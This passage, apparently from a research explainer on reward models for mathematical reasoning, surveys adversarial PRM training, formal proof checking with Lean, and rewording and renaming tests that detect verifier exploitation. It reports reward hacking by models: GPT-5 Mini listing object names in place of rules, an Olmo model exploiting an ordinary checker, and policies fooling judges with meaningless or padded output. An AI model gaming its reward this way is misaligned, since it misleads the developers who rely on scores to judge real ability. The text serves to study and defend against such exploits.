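Even these figures are uncertain, because they don't fit the published formulas. For an unedited solution, the minimum of the two scores can't exceed the PRM's own score, so the judge-based alarm should never produce a false positive. Both this alarm and the length-based one also need the original solution's score, which doesn't exist when a policy writes padded solutions from the start. For restatements, changing how the step scores are combined would probably help more than any of these defences.

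### Training a PRM against harder errors

A scorer can also be too insensitive to errors, and a remedy for inconsistency can easily make this worse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) addresses sensitivity directly by training a PRM together with a generator that alters correct steps to produce wrong ones the PRM will accept.

| Altered step | PRM's verdict | Generator's reward | PRM's reward |
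| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong | Accepts | +1 | −1 |
| Wrong | Rejects | 0 | +1 |
| Still correct | Accepts | −1 | +1 |
| Still correct | Rejects | −1 | −1 |

As the PRM improves, the generator has to produce subtler errors. On a problem about rolling a die, the generator at first miscounted the odd faces. Later in training, it took a plain average of probabilities where the problem required a weighted one. Half of the PRM's training steps came from reference solutions and half from current and past versions of the generator, so that the PRM would still detect older kinds of error.

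The resulting PRM guided four language models by checking up to five candidates for each step. Juneja and colleagues report an average gain of 3.4 points over the strongest earlier PRM, although a plain average of their accuracy figures gives about 2.3. The gain was about 5 points on OlympiadBench, a set of harder problems, but the new PRM never beat the earlier one on MATH-500.

The results were better with the PRM as a reward in GRPO. A 12-billion-parameter Gemma model improved from 76.8% to 86.8% on MATH-500, compared with 83.0% using the earlier PRM and 80.0% using rewards for the final answer alone. So training against a PRM doesn't always end in collapse. The method requires training two models instead of one, but using the finished PRM takes no more compute than before.

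This training could make equivalent solutions score less alike. A program decides whether an altered step is wrong by comparing its text, nouns, numbers, and order of operations with those of the reference solution. Solution B's "20 × 21 / 2" would look very different from a reference that uses pairing. If the program labels such a valid step as wrong, the generator gets full reward whenever the PRM correctly accepts it. The generator would then learn to produce valid steps that differ from the reference, and the PRM would learn to reject them. A rewording test before and after training would show whether this happens.

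The PRM also misses some errors. For example, it accepted a solution that applied the alternating series test to a series whose terms don't alternate. Juneja and colleagues suggest that their generator rarely produced errors involving a theorem's conditions.

Training on known exploits has the same limit. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge fine-tuned on the meaningless responses that had fooled it. Over ten training runs, the average number of wrong acceptances fell from 655 to 42, and the collapses they had caused stopped. But a new search found responses that judges trained this way accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

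### Formal proof checking

A proof assistant such as Lean checks every inference in a proof by fixed rules. If a policy writes its solutions as formal proofs, a proof by pairing and a proof by the formula both score 1 if complete. Neither wording nor elegance affects the score. This comes closer than any other method to scoring all valid solutions alike.

The guarantee covers only the formal statement, which may not match the intended problem. In Lean's mathematics library, for example, the range of 20 contains the numbers from 0 to 19. If someone formalizes the running problem as "the sum over the range of 20 is 210", every correct solution will fail, because that sum is 190. If the formal statement's assumptions contradict each other, anything follows from them, so a worthless proof can pass.

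Such mistakes are common enough to matter. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit that reported 4,833 findings across five formal benchmarks, 398 of them with a mechanical proof. Some of the faults let empty proofs pass, and others made problems impossible to solve.

Solutions written in ordinary prose must be translated before Lean can check them. Translation can make the scores inconsistent again, because a model may translate Solution B successfully but fail on Solution A, although both are correct. Some systems instead formalize only the final answer and search for their own proof of it. They treat A and B alike, but they would also accept the muddled solution that reaches 210 by adding 10 to 200.

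One such system, described by Gupta and Joshi, took the policy's most common answer to each problem as the reference answer, but only if Lean confirmed it. Of the accepted answers, 84.5% were right. The errors must come mainly from the translation, since Lean had checked the proofs. The answers were still accurate enough to be useful in training, and one resulting policy averaged 35.40 over nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56 for training with the true answers.

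### Using consistency tests as a warning during training

All these remedies can leave preferences that nobody has noticed, so it makes sense to watch for them during training. One way is to regularly reword a sample of the policy's solutions and track the average loss of score. A growing loss suggests that the policy is gaining reward through its wording. Tiwari and colleagues ran this test once, after training, and found that rewording removed 43% of the gain in score.

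The test should include the untrained policy's solutions as a control, but it doesn't need many. If individual score changes have a standard deviation of 0.2, the average over 200 solutions has a standard error of about 0.014, so an average loss of 0.05 would be easy to detect. Most of the work at each check is producing the 200 rewrites.

A rewording test would not have detected the collapse against the Qwen PRM, because a reworded version of the policy's empty opening line would presumably also get full marks. Counting correct answers on separate problems would have revealed it immediately, so that is the better check where reference answers exist. Rewording is more useful for proofs and other work without reference answers.

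*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) introduces a related test for the logic benchmark on which models listed labels instead of finding rules. The puzzles describe trains, and a typical rule is "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". The test renames every train and car, keeps properties such as color, and checks the same answer again. An answer that states a real rule still passes, but one that lists the old names fails.

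This test takes almost no compute because it reruns a program and needs no new output from the model. It also avoids invalid paraphrases, since consistent renaming can't change the logic of a puzzle.

GPT-5 Mini used such shortcuts on 0 of 1,000 puzzles at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium effort and 83 at high effort. It also found more genuine rules as its effort increased. More than half of the model configurations listed on the *Reward Hacking & SLR-Bench Leaderboard*, which applies the same test, used no shortcuts.

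Helff and colleagues then trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model for about 500 steps, one rewarded by the ordinary checker and the other by the checker that renames the objects. With the ordinary checker, the ordinary score and the score after renaming stayed close until about step 250. The ordinary score then kept rising while the score after renaming leveled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10. With the renaming checker, the gap stayed near zero throughout.

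The test detected the exploitation as it began, early enough to stop a run but not to prevent the exploit. Ray's method of attacking the checker before training could complement the test, at least for exploits that someone thinks to try.

Renaming works well for puzzles whose answer is a general rule. The nearest equivalent in mathematics is to ask for a formula and test it on new values. The formula n(n + 1)/2 would pass this test, while an answer that only gives 210 for n = 20 would fail when n changes. A complete written solution is harder to test this way because it has to change whenever the numbers in the problem do.

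A developer can also use a consistency test as part of the reward, as the renaming experiment did, but the policy then trains against the test. This is fairly safe with renaming, because the policy can't pass the test by learning a list of names. It is riskier with rewording, since the policy could learn to write solutions that keep an undeserved score after one particular model rewords them. Using a different rewording model for the warning test would keep that test partly independent.
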